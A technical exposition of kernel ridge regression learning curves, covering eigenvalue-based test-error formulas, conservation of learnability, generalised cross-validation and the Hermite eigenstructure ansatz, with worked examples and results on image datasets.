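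For example, suppose a kernel has 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.01, and there are 30 examples and no ridge. The equation gives κ = 0.425, so regression recovers 70% of a coefficient with a large eigenvalue and 2.3% of one with a small eigenvalue. The effective ridge nκ is 12.8, although the actual ridge is zero. Of this, 9.8 comes from the small eigenvalues and 3.0 from the unlearned part of the coefficients with large eigenvalues.

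Ringel and colleagues reach a similar answer with the renormalisation group, a method from physics that removes the least important variables one at a time and records their effect on the others. Each eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is too small for it to be learned adds that eigenvalue to the ridge. In the example this gives a ridge of 10, and the equivalent kernel formula then predicts 75% recovery for the large eigenvalues, compared with 70% from the full equation.

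The equation for V also gives the shape of the learning curve. If the eigenvalues fall like i^−r, V falls like n^−(r−1) while it is much larger than δ. Once V is much smaller than δ, more data mainly helps by averaging out label noise, and V falls more slowly, like (n/δ)^(−(r−1)/r). For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, r is 2, so the error falls like 1/n at first and like 1/√n later.

Sollich and Halees compared the approximation with simulated regressions on up to 300 examples, for smooth and rough kernels in one to four dimensions. It was generally closer to the simulation results than any of the rigorous bounds available at the time. It was less accurate for Gaussian inputs than for uniform ones. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), Sollich first conjectured that this approximation and a cruder one were bounds on the learning curve, then found counterexamples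 with Halees.

### Learnability and its conservation

The fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) approximates the learnability of the eigenfunction φ_i, and learnability obeys an exact law. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a model whose target is φ_i itself, trained on the values of φ_i at the n training inputs. Learnability is the coefficient of φ_i in the model's prediction, averaged over training sets. For any single training set, this coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and adding an example never lowers it. Raising one eigenvalue never lowers the coefficient for its own eigenfunction or raises the coefficient for any other.

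Without a ridge, the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions sum to n. The proof takes a few lines. When the target is φ_i, the prediction is

Σ_{j,k} K(x, x_j) [(K + δI)⁻¹]_{jk} φ_i(x_k)

By Mercer's theorem, the coefficient of φ_i in the function K(x, x_j) is λ_i φ_i(x_j). So for this training set, the coefficient of φ_i in the prediction is

Σ_{j,k} λ_i φ_i(x_j) φ_i(x_k) [(K + δI)⁻¹]_{jk}

When we sum over i, Mercer's theorem lets us replace Σ λ_i φ_i(x_j) φ_i(x_k) with K(x_j, x_k). The result is the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, which equals Σ μ_i/(μ_i + δ), where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. This sum is the effective number of parameters from the first section. If δ = 0 and the kernel matrix is invertible, every term is 1 and the sum is n. With a ridge (δ > 0), the sum is less than n.

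This holds for every training set separately, with no assumption about the eigenfunctions. The equation for κ is consistent with this, since at δ = 0 it requires the fractions λ_i/(λ_i + κ) to sum to n. In the case with 30 training examples, the learnabilities sum to 7 over the ten large eigenvalues and to 23 over the thousand small ones.

Because a kernel has only n units of learnability to divide among targets, no kernel can learn every target well. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) calls this a no-free-lunch theorem for kernel regression. The classical no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible target functions, nearly all of which look like noise. The kernel version needs only one complete set of orthogonal targets, so it can be informative about particular tasks.

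Simon and colleagues apply it to the parity function, which takes d inputs of +1 or −1 and reports whether the number of +1s is even or odd. Take d to be odd. For a fully connected network, the eigenfunctions are the parities of subsets of the inputs, and among the 2^(d−1) subsets of odd size, the full set has the smallest eigenvalue and so the smallest learnability. Its share of the n units is then at most n/2^(d−1). Since the error is at least the square of one minus the learnability, the test error is at least

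(1 − n/2^(d−1))²

With 31 inputs and 100 million examples, this is 0.82. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

### The test error for a given target

So far, V has described the error only for targets drawn from the prior. For a particular target f = Σ v_i φ_i, the learnabilities are L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), σ² is the variance of the label noise, and E is the expected squared error against a new noisy label. Subtracting σ² from E gives the error against f itself. The ridge δ need not equal σ².

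The prediction's i-th coefficient has mean L_i v_i. Simon and colleagues find that its variance over training sets is L_i² E/n. It is as if each of the n training labels carried noise as large as the entire test error. The total error is the squared bias plus the label noise plus the sum of these variances:

E = Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ² + (E/n) Σ L_i²

E again appears on both sides, and solving for it gives the formula that this line of work is after:

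E = [n/(n − Σ L_i²)] · [Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²]

The formula no longer contains a matrix. A part of the target that regression has learned completely contributes nothing, while a part with learnability zero contributes v_i², as label noise of that variance would. As a check, if the target is drawn from the prior, so that v_i² is λ_i on average, and if σ² = δ, the formula simplifies to E = nκ = δ + V, which agrees with the earlier derivation.

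The factor in front, n/(n − Σ L_i²), shows how much regression overfits noise. Take the kernel with 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 small ones, with no ridge, and vary the small ones:

| Examples | Factor, small eigenvalues 0.01 | Factor, small eigenvalues 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 16.3 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In the last column, the error on noisy labels rises steeply when n reaches 10 and then falls, a pattern called double descent. With ten examples, nearly all ten units of learnability go to the ten large eigenvalues, so regression fits the noise with the ten corresponding eigenfunctions alone. When the small eigenvalues are larger, they act as an effective ridge and there is no peak. For a noiseless target equal to one of the ten leading eigenfunctions, 30 examples and small eigenvalues of 0.01, the formula gives an error of 1.22 · 0.298² = 0.109.

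A learning curve can have many such peaks. In *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, Sollich studied inputs with d coordinates of +1 or −1, where all eigenfunctions of degree s have the same eigenvalue, of order d^−s. When n is of order d², regression has already learned the functions of degree 1 and is learning those of degree 2, while the higher degrees act as noise. Each degree gives the learning curve a plateau. If the ridge is small enough, the curve can also have a peak before each plateau, and with a suitable kernel it can have arbitrarily many peaks. With d = 10, simulated learning curves had up to three peaks, and the formula described the curves well.

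These predictions are averages over training sets, so they would be of limited use if individual training sets gave very different results. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, the learnabilities varied little from one training set to the next, especially when n was large.

### Where the formula comes from

Researchers have derived this formula several times. The earliest derivation Simon and colleagues know of is in Sollich's 2001 paper on mismatched models. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan rederived it in 2020, connected it to the neural tangent kernel, and extended the work in 2021. Arthur Jacot and coauthors obtained an equivalent result in 2020 by a different route. Statisticians studying linear regression with many features developed comparable formulas, and according to Simon and colleagues the two communities were largely unaware of each other.

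Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan used the replica method from statistical physics. Averages over the posterior follow from the logarithm of its normalising constant Z, and the logarithm stops the average over datasets from splitting into separate averages over the examples. The method uses the identity

log Z = lim (Z^Q − 1)/Q as Q → 0

For a whole number Q, Z^Q describes Q copies of the regression that share one training set. Since the examples are independent, averaging Z^Q over datasets gives an integral over one input, raised to the power n. The integral is tractable if the errors of the copies, as functions of a random input, are jointly Gaussian. The last step is to compute the answer for whole numbers Q and extrapolate to Q = 0. Nobody has justified this extrapolation in general, but it has worked well in physics.

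Jacot and coauthors used random matrix theory, which shows that certain functions of a large random matrix are nearly the same for every draw. Here the matrix is the table Ψ of eigenfunction values, and the usual assumption is that its entries behave like independent Gaussians.

Simon and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids both methods. Remove the i-th eigenfunction from the kernel, and write K_(i) for the kernel matrix without it and φ_i for the vector of its values at the training inputs. Without a ridge, a standard identity for matrix inverses then gives the i-th learnability on one training set exactly:

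λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), where κ_i = 1/(φ_iᵀ K_(i)⁻¹ φ_i)

Removing one eigenfunction out of very many should change very little, so κ_i should be almost the same for every i and every training set. The conservation law requires the learnabilities to sum to n, which determines this common value, κ. We can add a ridge back at the end by slightly increasing every eigenvalue.

### Two features, worked exactly

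How large can the error be when there are only a few eigenfunctions? Take two independent features φ_1 and φ_2, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and the kernel

K(x, x') = 3φ_1(x)φ_1(x') + φ_2(x)φ_2(x')

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1. There is one training example x_1, no noise and no ridge, and the target is φ_1. The kernel matrix is the single number K(x_1, x_1) = 3 + 1 = 4, so the prediction is

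φ_1(x_1) K(x, x_1)/4 = 0.75 φ_1(x) ± 0.25 φ_2(x)

The sign is + if the two features agree at x_1 and − if they differ. For either sign, the error is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The learnability of φ_1 is 0.75, and the same calculation with φ_2 as the target gives a learnability of 0.25.

The formula requires 3/(3 + κ) + 1/(1 + κ) = 1, which means κ² = 3 and κ = √3.

| | Exact, ±1 features | Formula |
|---|---|---|
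| Learnability of φ_1 | 0.75 | 0.634 |
| Learnability of φ_2 | 0.25 | 0.366 |
| Error, target φ_1 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

Both columns of learnabilities sum to 1, as they must. But the formula's error is more than twice the true one.

The Gaussian assumption accounts for the whole gap. If φ_1(x_1) and φ_2(x_1) are independent standard Gaussian values a and b instead of ±1, the learnability of φ_1 on one example is 3a²/(3a² + b²), which varies with the draw and averages √3/(√3 + 1) = 0.634. The average error is 1/(2√3) = 0.289. So for Gaussian features the formula is exactly right here, even with one example and two eigenvalues. Unlike features that are always ±1, Gaussian features sometimes produce a training input where φ_1 is close to zero and φ_2 is large, which gives little information about φ_1.

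The discrepancy also appears in the shortcut of Simon and colleagues. For the ±1 features, the exact values are κ_1 = 1 and κ_2 = 3, and the formula replaces both with √3. The difference matters less when there are more features. With 100 independent ±1 features of eigenvalue 3 and 100 of eigenvalue 1, the exact values of κ_i are 397 and 399, and the formula gives 397.5 for both. For a target with eigenvalue 3, the exact error after one example is 0.99125, and the formula gives 0.99126.

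If the target is φ_2 in the two-feature problem, the exact error after one example is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. With no data, the prediction is zero and the error is 1, so the example increases the error. This happens because regression attributes most of the label to φ_1, which has the larger eigenvalue. Simon and colleagues derive from the formula that the error initially rises for any eigenfunction with λ_i below Σλ_j²/(2(Σλ_j + δ)). That threshold is 1.25 here, and λ_2 is below it, so the formula correctly predicts an initial rise for φ_2. By n = 1, however, the predicted error has already fallen back to 0.87.

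### When the eigenfunctions are not Gaussian

The ±1 features and the Gaussian features have the same eigenvalues and the same target coefficients, but their errors are 0.125 and 0.289, so no formula that contains only eigenvalues and coefficients can be right for both. Sollich and Halees used another solvable example to make a similar point, that there are limits in principle to how accurate an approximation based on eigenvalues alone can be.

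Common kernels are far from the Gaussian case. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2024) considers a squared exponential kernel with one-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Every eigenfunction has an average square of 1, but for a suitable length-scale the third and all higher moments grow exponentially with the index i. The later eigenfunctions are therefore close to zero at most inputs and very large at a few. Even for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in three dimensions, the third moments of the spherical harmonics grow without limit. The eigenfunctions are not independent either, since they are all functions of the same input.

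Simon and colleagues say there is no satisfying explanation yet for why the formula works as well as it does. There is a precedent in random matrix theory, where many properties of a large random matrix depend only on the means and variances of its entries, much as a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever the terms are. Simon and colleagues also found that the formula agreed well with regression on a circle, a hypercube, a sphere and real images (see the next section).

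The input dimension seems to matter. Ringel and colleagues compute the first correction to the equivalent kernel, which contains averages of φ_i φ_j φ_k² over the data distribution. When such an average is nonzero for i ≠ j, part of the target's i-th component can appear in the average prediction as a spurious j-th component. These averages vanish for Gaussian eigenfunctions with mean zero. In high dimensions, an eigenfunction is plausibly close to Gaussian because it typically adds up contributions from many coordinates, but this argument doesn't apply in one or two dimensions.

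In 2022, Umberto Tomasini, Antonio Sclocchi and Matthieu Wyart studied the Laplace kernel on low-dimensional data and found settings in which the formula predicts the learning curve correctly when the ridge is large enough but fails when it is small. Predictions for low-dimensional data are therefore most suspect in the ridgeless case.

### Versions with proofs

Chen Cheng and Andrea Montanari proved in 2022 that the formula holds for ridge regression up to a small relative error at finite n, even with infinitely many features. Their conditions on the features are restrictive, and Barzilai and Shamir list the result among those whose assumptions fail for common kernels. Theodor Misiakiewicz and Basil Saeed weakened the conditions in 2024. Their result doesn't require independent eigenfunctions, but it requires the eigenvalues to decay suitably and certain sums over the eigenfunctions to stay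 close to their averages.

Barzilai and Shamir prove upper bounds on the error instead of predicting it exactly. This lets them use assumptions mild enough to cover nearly all common kernels, including the NTK, with any ridge, any amount of noise and any number of inputs. They split the kernel matrix into a part from the first k eigenfunctions and a part from all the others. The eigenvalues of the first part are close to those expected from the kernel's own eigenvalues. The second part is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, so it acts as a ridge, which is a rigorous counterpart of the effective ridge in the formula.

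The effect can be substantial. A naive guess for the smallest eigenvalue of K/n is λ_n. If λ_k falls like 1/(k log² k), this guess is of order 1/(n log² n), but Barzilai and Shamir prove that the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order 1/(n log n).

Barzilai and Shamir's bounds show that in high dimensions, kernel regression can fit noisy labels perfectly while its error beyond the noise itself still goes to zero. In a fixed dimension, the bounds only guarantee that the harm from fitting noise cannot grow quickly. They leave constant factors undetermined, so they describe how the error scales but cannot replace the formula for calculating its value. Barzilai and Shamir also warn that results that assume well-behaved features may be too optimistic.

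### What one still has to know

The formula replaces an n-by-n inverse with one scalar equation, but it requires every eigenvalue λ_i and every target coefficient v_i. Both depend on the data distribution, which in practice we know only through samples. Simon and colleagues therefore call the formula the "omniscient risk estimator". We can derive the eigenfunctions from symmetry for idealised data, such as uniform inputs on a sphere, but not for photographs.

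One can estimate the leading eigenvalues and eigenfunctions numerically from a large sample, and Ringel and colleagues expect these estimates to be good for the eigenfunctions that regression can learn. But they see no real advantage in diagonalising a kernel over running the regression, for computation or interpretation, unless the data are simple enough to treat analytically. They credit Itay Lavie and Ringel with a partial solution, which is to compute the eigenfunctions for a convenient idealised distribution and use them to prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn a target under the real distribution.

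We don't need to know each small eigenvalue to estimate κ, because eigenvalues well below κ affect it almost entirely through their sum. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the average of K(x, x) over the data, which we can compute without diagonalising the kernel. Subtracting the large eigenvalues from this average gives the sum of the small ones.

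## Can learning curves of real datasets be predicted without diagonalising a kernel matrix?

Learning curves can be predicted without diagonalising a kernel matrix if the kernel treats every direction of the input alike and the inputs look roughly Gaussian. The first condition holds for the kernels of fully connected networks but not for those of convolutional ones. A one-line formula then gives the kernel's eigenvalues from the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. The prediction also requires measuring the target function, which with real labels takes about as much computation as factorising a large kernel matrix.

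### Tests that use the whole dataset

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, treated 8,000 MNIST images as the entire data distribution, each with probability 1/8,000, to obtain the eigenvalues and target coefficients for the test-error formula. The eigenfunctions are then exactly the eigenvectors of the 8,000-by-8,000 kernel matrix, and projecting the labels onto them gives the coefficients. For the NTK of a three-layer network, they describe a perfect match between the formula, kernel regression on random subsets of the images, and trained networks.

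This is a good test of the formula, because the eigenfunctions for handwritten digits need not behave like the independent Gaussian variables in its derivation. But the calculation used every image and label, including those used to test the regression, so it isn't a forecast. This is why it is called "omniscient", a name that comes from *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022).

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, also solved the eigenvalue problem on the dataset itself, and used the result to explain why some tasks are easier than others. Telling 0s from 1s in MNIST takes fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The difference comes from the targets, because the NTK's eigenvalues are nearly the same for both pairs of digits. The labels for 0s and 1s lie mostly along the first few eigenfunctions,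 while those for 8s and 9s are spread over many more. MNIST and CIFAR-10 also have similar eigenvalues under a squared exponential kernel, but very different target coefficients. With label noise added, both datasets showed double descent, as the formula predicts.

In a smaller test, Simon and colleagues used ten points on a circle as the whole data distribution and each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The conservation law for learnability, which is exact for kernel regression, also held approximately for wide networks.

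Eigenvalues computed from a sample of m images can be used in place of the true ones to forecast the error on new images only while the training set size, n, is much smaller than m. A kernel matrix for m images has m eigenvectors, so at n = m with no ridge, the formula gives κ = 0 and, for noiseless labels, a test error of zero. That is correct if the m images are the whole population, but wrong for new images. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, diagonalised a 25,000-by-25,000 matrix and found that the predictions became less accurate as n approached 25,000. Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, converge so slowly with sample size that a trend seen in one sample may not hold for the true spectrum.

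### Test error from the training set alone

One way around this is to skip the eigenvalues and estimate the test error directly from the training set. Suppose we leave out training example i, fit the other n − 1 examples and predict y_i. The error of this prediction follows from the full fit, with no need to refit. It is α_i/A_ii, where A = (K + δI)⁻¹ and α = Ay are the usual regression weights. Generalised cross-validation, which Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces each A_ii with the average of the diagonal entries, tr(A)/n, and then averages the squared errors:

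GCV = n |α|² / tr(A)²

In the two-point example from the first section, without a ridge, the weights are (2, −2) and the eigenvalues of A are 1/1.5 and 1/0.5, so |α|² = 8, tr(A) = 2.67 and GCV = 2.25. This matches the squared error in the previous section, where the prediction from the first example alone missed the second label by 1.5. GCV gives this estimate even though the training error is zero.

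The formula works because tr(A) contains an estimate of κ. For any training set, the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions sum to tr(KA), which equals n − δ tr(A). In the approximate theory they sum to n − δ/κ. Equating the two gives

κ ≈ 1/tr(A)

The theory also predicts that the training error is (δ/nκ)² times the test error. Since the fit misses the training labels by δα, the training error is δ²|α|²/n. Solving for the test error gives nκ²|α|², which is the GCV formula. Arthur Jacot and coauthors derived the same expression from random matrix theory in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (2020). They call κ the signal capture threshold, and they found the formula very accurate for various classical kernels on MNIST and on Higgs, a particle physics dataset.

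Wei and colleagues tested the estimate on much larger kernels. They computed the empirical NTKs of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, mostly pretrained on ImageNet, on five image datasets. Over a wide range of training set sizes and ridges, more than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true test error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between estimated and true error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999 across the datasets. An estimate based on the eigenvalues alone, with two constants fitted to the true errors, had correlations from 0.08 to 0.98. A measure based on the norm of the fitted function, which many classical error bounds use, was negatively correlated with the error. As the training set grew, the norm rose quickly while the test error fell.

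They also proved that the estimate is accurate whenever a certain law of random matrices holds. If labels and kernel values have typical size at most 1, the estimate is off by at most order √n/δ, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. This bound is uninformative when the ridge is very small, and the estimates were in fact slightly less accurate there than at larger ridges.

GCV again requires the inverse (K + δI)⁻¹, including its trace, and gives the test error only for the current number of examples. To extrapolate, Wei and colleagues computed 1/tr(K⁻¹) for several training set sizes. With no ridge, this estimates κ, which falls with n at the same rate as the eigenvalues fall with i. A similar calculation with the labels gives the decay of the target's squared coefficients. If these fall like i^−(1+b), the noise is low and the ridge is well chosen, the test error falls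 like n^−b, which is roughly the sum of the squared coefficients beyond the n-th.

| Kernel on CIFAR-100 | Eigenvalues | Squared coefficients | Predicted b | Measured b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34-layer network, random weights | i^−1.48 | i^−1.02 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Same network, pretrained on ImageNet | i^−1.26 | i^−1.13 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Doubling the data lowers the error by about 8% with the pretrained kernel and 1% with the random one. The pretrained kernel does better because its leading eigenfunctions fit the labels better. Its eigenvalues fall more slowly than the random kernel's, so the improvement doesn't come from concentrating the kernel on a few directions.

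An estimate of test error can also serve as a training objective. In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) adjusted a network's weights by gradient descent to minimise the GCV estimate for its own empirical NTK, then predicted with that kernel instead of the network. On 121 small classification datasets the average accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.1% for the NTK of a normally trained network, 82.7% for a fixed NTK and 79.4% for a neural network. The 0.4-point lead over the normally trained network's NTK is small, and they report the best accuracy over a grid of settings, which makes the method look better than it is. The derivation of the estimate also assumes a kernel chosen without looking at the labels, so tuning the kernel to minimise the estimate could push it below the true test error. Schwab and colleagues leave guarantees for this kind of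 training to future work.

### Eigenvalues from the variances of the data

Karkada and colleagues avoid the kernel matrix. Their method applies to kernels that stay the same when both inputs are rotated together, such as the squared exponential kernel, the Laplace kernel, and the NNGP kernel and NTK of a fully connected network. It first subtracts the mean from the inputs and computes their covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components of the data, and its eigenvalues γ_1 ≥ γ_2 ≥ … are the variances along them. Dividing the coordinate along the i-th principal component by √γ_i gives a coordinate z_i with variance 1.

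The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. The first few Hermite polynomials are

h_0(z) = 1, h_1(z) = z, h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6

If z is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of h_j(z)h_k(z) is 1 for j = k and 0 otherwise. Each approximate eigenfunction is the product of the polynomials h_{a_i}(z_i), where a_i is its degree in coordinate i.

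The kernel affects only the eigenvalues. Let r² be the sum of all the variances, so that r is the typical length of an input. On the sphere of radius r, a rotation-invariant kernel depends only on x · x', and we can expand it as

K(x, x') = Σ (c_k/k!) (x · x')^k

For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ, the coefficients are c_k = e^{−r²/ℓ²}/ℓ^{2k}. The approximate eigenvalue of a polynomial with degrees a_1, a_2, … is then

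λ = c_k γ_1^{a_1} γ_2^{a_2} ⋯, where k = a_1 + a_2 + …

Karkada and colleagues call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so 3,072 variances and one coefficient c_2 give the eigenvalues of about 4.7 million quadratic functions.

For example, take a squared exponential kernel with ℓ² = 10 and two inputs with variances 1 and 0.05. Each extra degree in z_1 multiplies the eigenvalue by 1/10, and each extra degree in z_2 multiplies it by 0.05/10 = 0.005. We can compare this with the exact solution for Gaussian inputs from the first section. If s = γ/ℓ², the exact factor is 2s/(1 + 2s + √(1 + 4s)), which is close to s when s is small. Relative to the eigenvalue of the constant function, the two calculations give:

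| Function | Approximate eigenvalue | Exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| h_2(z_1) | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| z_2 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| h_3(z_1) | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| z_1 z_2 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

The quadratic function of the strong coordinate, h_2(z_1), has a larger eigenvalue than the linear function of the weak one, z_2. With a large ridge, the number of examples needed to learn a function is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so z_2 needs about twice as many examples as h_2(z_1), going by the approximate eigenvalues. With uniform data on a high-dimensional sphere, regression with such a kernel learns all the linear functions before any quadratic one, but with uneven data the order depends on which directions a function uses as well as on its degree.

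### Why Hermite polynomials appear

The reason is easiest to see with one input x of variance γ and a squared exponential kernel much wider than the data. The kernel is then close to

1 + (xx')/ℓ² + (xx')²/(2ℓ⁴) + …

and each term is much smaller than the one before. The first term is by far the largest, so the leading eigenfunction is nearly constant. The second term adds an eigenfunction close to x. The third term contains x², but eigenfunctions must be orthogonal, and x² has a nonzero average. Subtracting that average leaves x² − γ, which is h_2 up to scale. At each further step, we take the next power of x and subtract whatever overlaps with the earlier functions. This is the Gram–Schmidt process, and for Gaussian data it produces the Hermite polynomials. For data spread uniformly over an interval, it would produce the Legendre polynomials instead.

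The same calculation gives the eigenvalue. The function h_2 is orthogonal to 1 and x, so the first two terms of the kernel contribute nothing to the eigenvalue. The average of x² h_2(x/√γ) is √2 γ, so the third term contributes (√2 γ)²/(2ℓ⁴) = γ²/ℓ⁴, as the ansatz predicts. The neglected terms change this by a relative amount of order γ/ℓ².

Karkada and colleagues proved two theorems for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix of full rank. The first shows that for the squared exponential kernel, the true eigenvalues and eigenfunctions converge to the approximate ones as ℓ goes to infinity. The second shows that the error shrinks in proportion to ε for every kernel that depends only on x · x' and whose coefficients satisfy c_{k+1} ≤ εc_k. The theorems are nontrivial even though the kernel itself approaches a constant in both limits, because they also give the relative sizes of the remaining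 eigenvalues, which affect what regression learns after the first example.

Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) worked on the same problem at the same time in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*. They prove that, for Gaussian inputs and kernels that depend only on x · x', each eigenvalue lies between two constant multiples of the product γ_1^{a_1} γ_2^{a_2} ⋯, with constants independent of the input dimension d. This supports the ansatz without requiring a wide kernel, but the bounds don't determine the eigenfunctions, which Wortsman and Loureiro note aren't exactly Hermite polynomials. To analyse the test error, they switch to a kernel built directly from Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues argue that their own result justifies the switch, because the switch changes the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions only slightly.

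Wortsman and Loureiro assume that the variances of the d input coordinates sum to 1 and that the i-th falls like i^−b. Their result on test error also assumes b is below 1. Learning a quadratic function of the strongest coordinate then takes on the order of d^{2(1−b)} examples, instead of d² when all coordinates have equal variance. With 10,000 input coordinates and b = 0.5, that is of order 10⁴ examples instead of 10⁸. A quadratic function of the weakest coordinate still takes of order d² examples, so uneven variances help only if the target depends on the strong coordinates. The smallest linear eigenvalue is of order 1/d and the largest quadratic one is of order d^{−2(1−b)}, so some quadratic functions have larger eigenvalues than some linear ones when b exceeds 0.5.

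### Predictions for image datasets

Photographs are not Gaussian, so whether the ansatz works for them is an empirical question. Karkada and colleagues compared it with numerically computed eigenvalues and eigenvectors in four cases:

- squared exponential kernel, synthetic Gaussian data
- squared exponential kernel, CIFAR-5m
- Laplace kernel, SVHN (photographs of house numbers)
- ReLU NTK, ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels

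The predicted and computed eigenvalues agreed closely in all four cases. Individual eigenvectors are hard to compare, because when two eigenvalues are almost equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is almost an eigenvector too. So the researchers grouped functions with similar eigenvalues. Each predicted group overlapped mainly with the corresponding computed group, apart from discrepancies among the smallest eigenvalues, which they attribute mainly to the limited size of the kernel matrix.

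Predicting a learning curve also requires the target's coefficients. If the target is a Hermite polynomial of the images, the coefficients are known and only the covariance matrix has to be measured. For such targets on ImageNet, the method predicted how many examples were needed to reduce the error to 0.5, including the constant factor that scaling laws leave out.

The target's coefficients are harder to estimate for real labels. For exactly Gaussian data, one could estimate each coefficient by averaging the product of the label and the corresponding polynomial. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so this method counts part of the target more than once. Karkada and colleagues therefore evaluated 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 labelled images and removed the overlaps with the Gram–Schmidt process. Their predictions closely followed the measured learning curves for tasks such as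 separating vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and odd digits from even ones in SVHN. A prediction that assumed equal variance in every direction was far off.

Removing the overlaps takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for a Cholesky factorisation of the kernel matrix for the same 80,000 images. Diagonalising that matrix would take several times more operations than the factorisation. Subtracting one polynomial at a time from the labels takes fewer operations and works when the target is spread over many polynomials, but real targets often have a few large coefficients. The main saving in computation is that the coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so they can be measured once and reused for every kernel, length-scale and ridge. Single precision is also enough, whereas diagonalising a kernel matrix typically takes double precision.

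We can't measure the parts of the target that 80,000 examples are too few to determine. Karkada and colleagues note that finding the full expansion from a sample is exactly as hard as the original learning problem. So for real labels, the method is better at predicting how a different kernel would perform on data we already have than at predicting how much ten times more data would help.

### When the approximation fails

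The kernel must be wide compared with the data, or more precisely, γ_1 c_{k+1} must be much smaller than c_k. The one-dimensional example from the first section, with inputs of standard deviation 0.5 and a length-scale of 0.41, violates this condition. There s = 1.5, so the ansatz predicts that each eigenvalue is 50% larger than the one before, but it is actually 55% smaller. In experiments on synthetic data with γ_1 = 0.83, the approximation broke down once the length-scale fell to about 1.

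For kernels with a sharp peak at x = x', such as the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, the inputs must also have nearly equal lengths, because the expansion in powers of x · x' holds only on a sphere. For Gaussian data, the relative variance of |x|² is 2/D, where D = (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i² is the effective dimension. Karkada and colleagues found that a D of about 20 is usually enough for the Laplace kernel. But CIFAR-5m has a D of about 9, so for these kernels they partly equalised the variances of the images and rescaled every image to the same length. The predictions for the Laplace kernel failed on real labels without the rescaling. The squared exponential kernel doesn't need a high effective dimension.

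Even with this preparation, the coefficients c_k of the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK eventually grow faster than exponentially, so the predicted eigenvalues would increase without limit at high degree. The researchers therefore stopped at a degree between 5 and 10 and added the sum of the remaining eigenvalues to the ridge. They also had to give the biases of the ReLU network three to four times the variance of the weights, which has the same effect as using a wide kernel. The method therefore applies best to somewhat unusual networks, with large biases and preprocessed inputs.

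The last condition is that the data are "Gaussian enough", which nobody has defined precisely. The approximation was best on CIFAR-10, worse on SVHN, worse still on MNIST, and only roughly right on a table of mushroom characteristics. Histograms of the leading principal components show the same ranking, looking fairly Gaussian for CIFAR-10 and not at all Gaussian for the mushrooms. Surprisingly, the theory does better on more complicated images, probably because each component adds up many pixels. Without a numerical criterion, the safest way to check whether the ansatz holds for a new dataset is to diagonalise a moderately large kernel matrix and compare the results with the theory's predictions.

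The full prediction also combines an ansatz that assumes Gaussian inputs with a test-error formula that assumes Gaussian eigenfunctions, and these assumptions can't both be exactly true. If z_1 is Gaussian, the eigenfunction h_2(z_1) = (z_1² − 1)/√2 is not, since it never falls below −0.71. The learning curves suggest that the resulting error is small for images, but there is no proof of this for any real dataset.

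### Networks that learn features

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the ansatz applies outside the kernel regime. They trained ReLU networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time and counted the steps until the error fell to 0.1. The networks had two hidden layers of 8,192 units and were scaled so that the hidden layers learn features. The inputs were Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, with fresh examples at every step.

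The networks learned the polynomials in the order of the approximate eigenvalues, but training time scaled as λ^−1/2 rather than the λ^−1 of a fixed kernel. A polynomial whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another's therefore takes only about 10 times as long to learn in these networks, compared with 100 times as long in the kernel regime. The exponent was the same across different depths, widths, learning rates, batch sizes and input variances. It changed with the strength of feature learning, returning to −1 when the networks were scaled back towards the kernel regime and reaching about −0.4 with stronger feature learning.

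No one has yet derived the exponent −1/2. The experiment measured training time with unlimited data, not the number of examples required, and each target was a single polynomial. A network that learns several polynomials at once might use features from one to learn another faster, which a fixed kernel can't do.

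## What can the formulas say about robustness?

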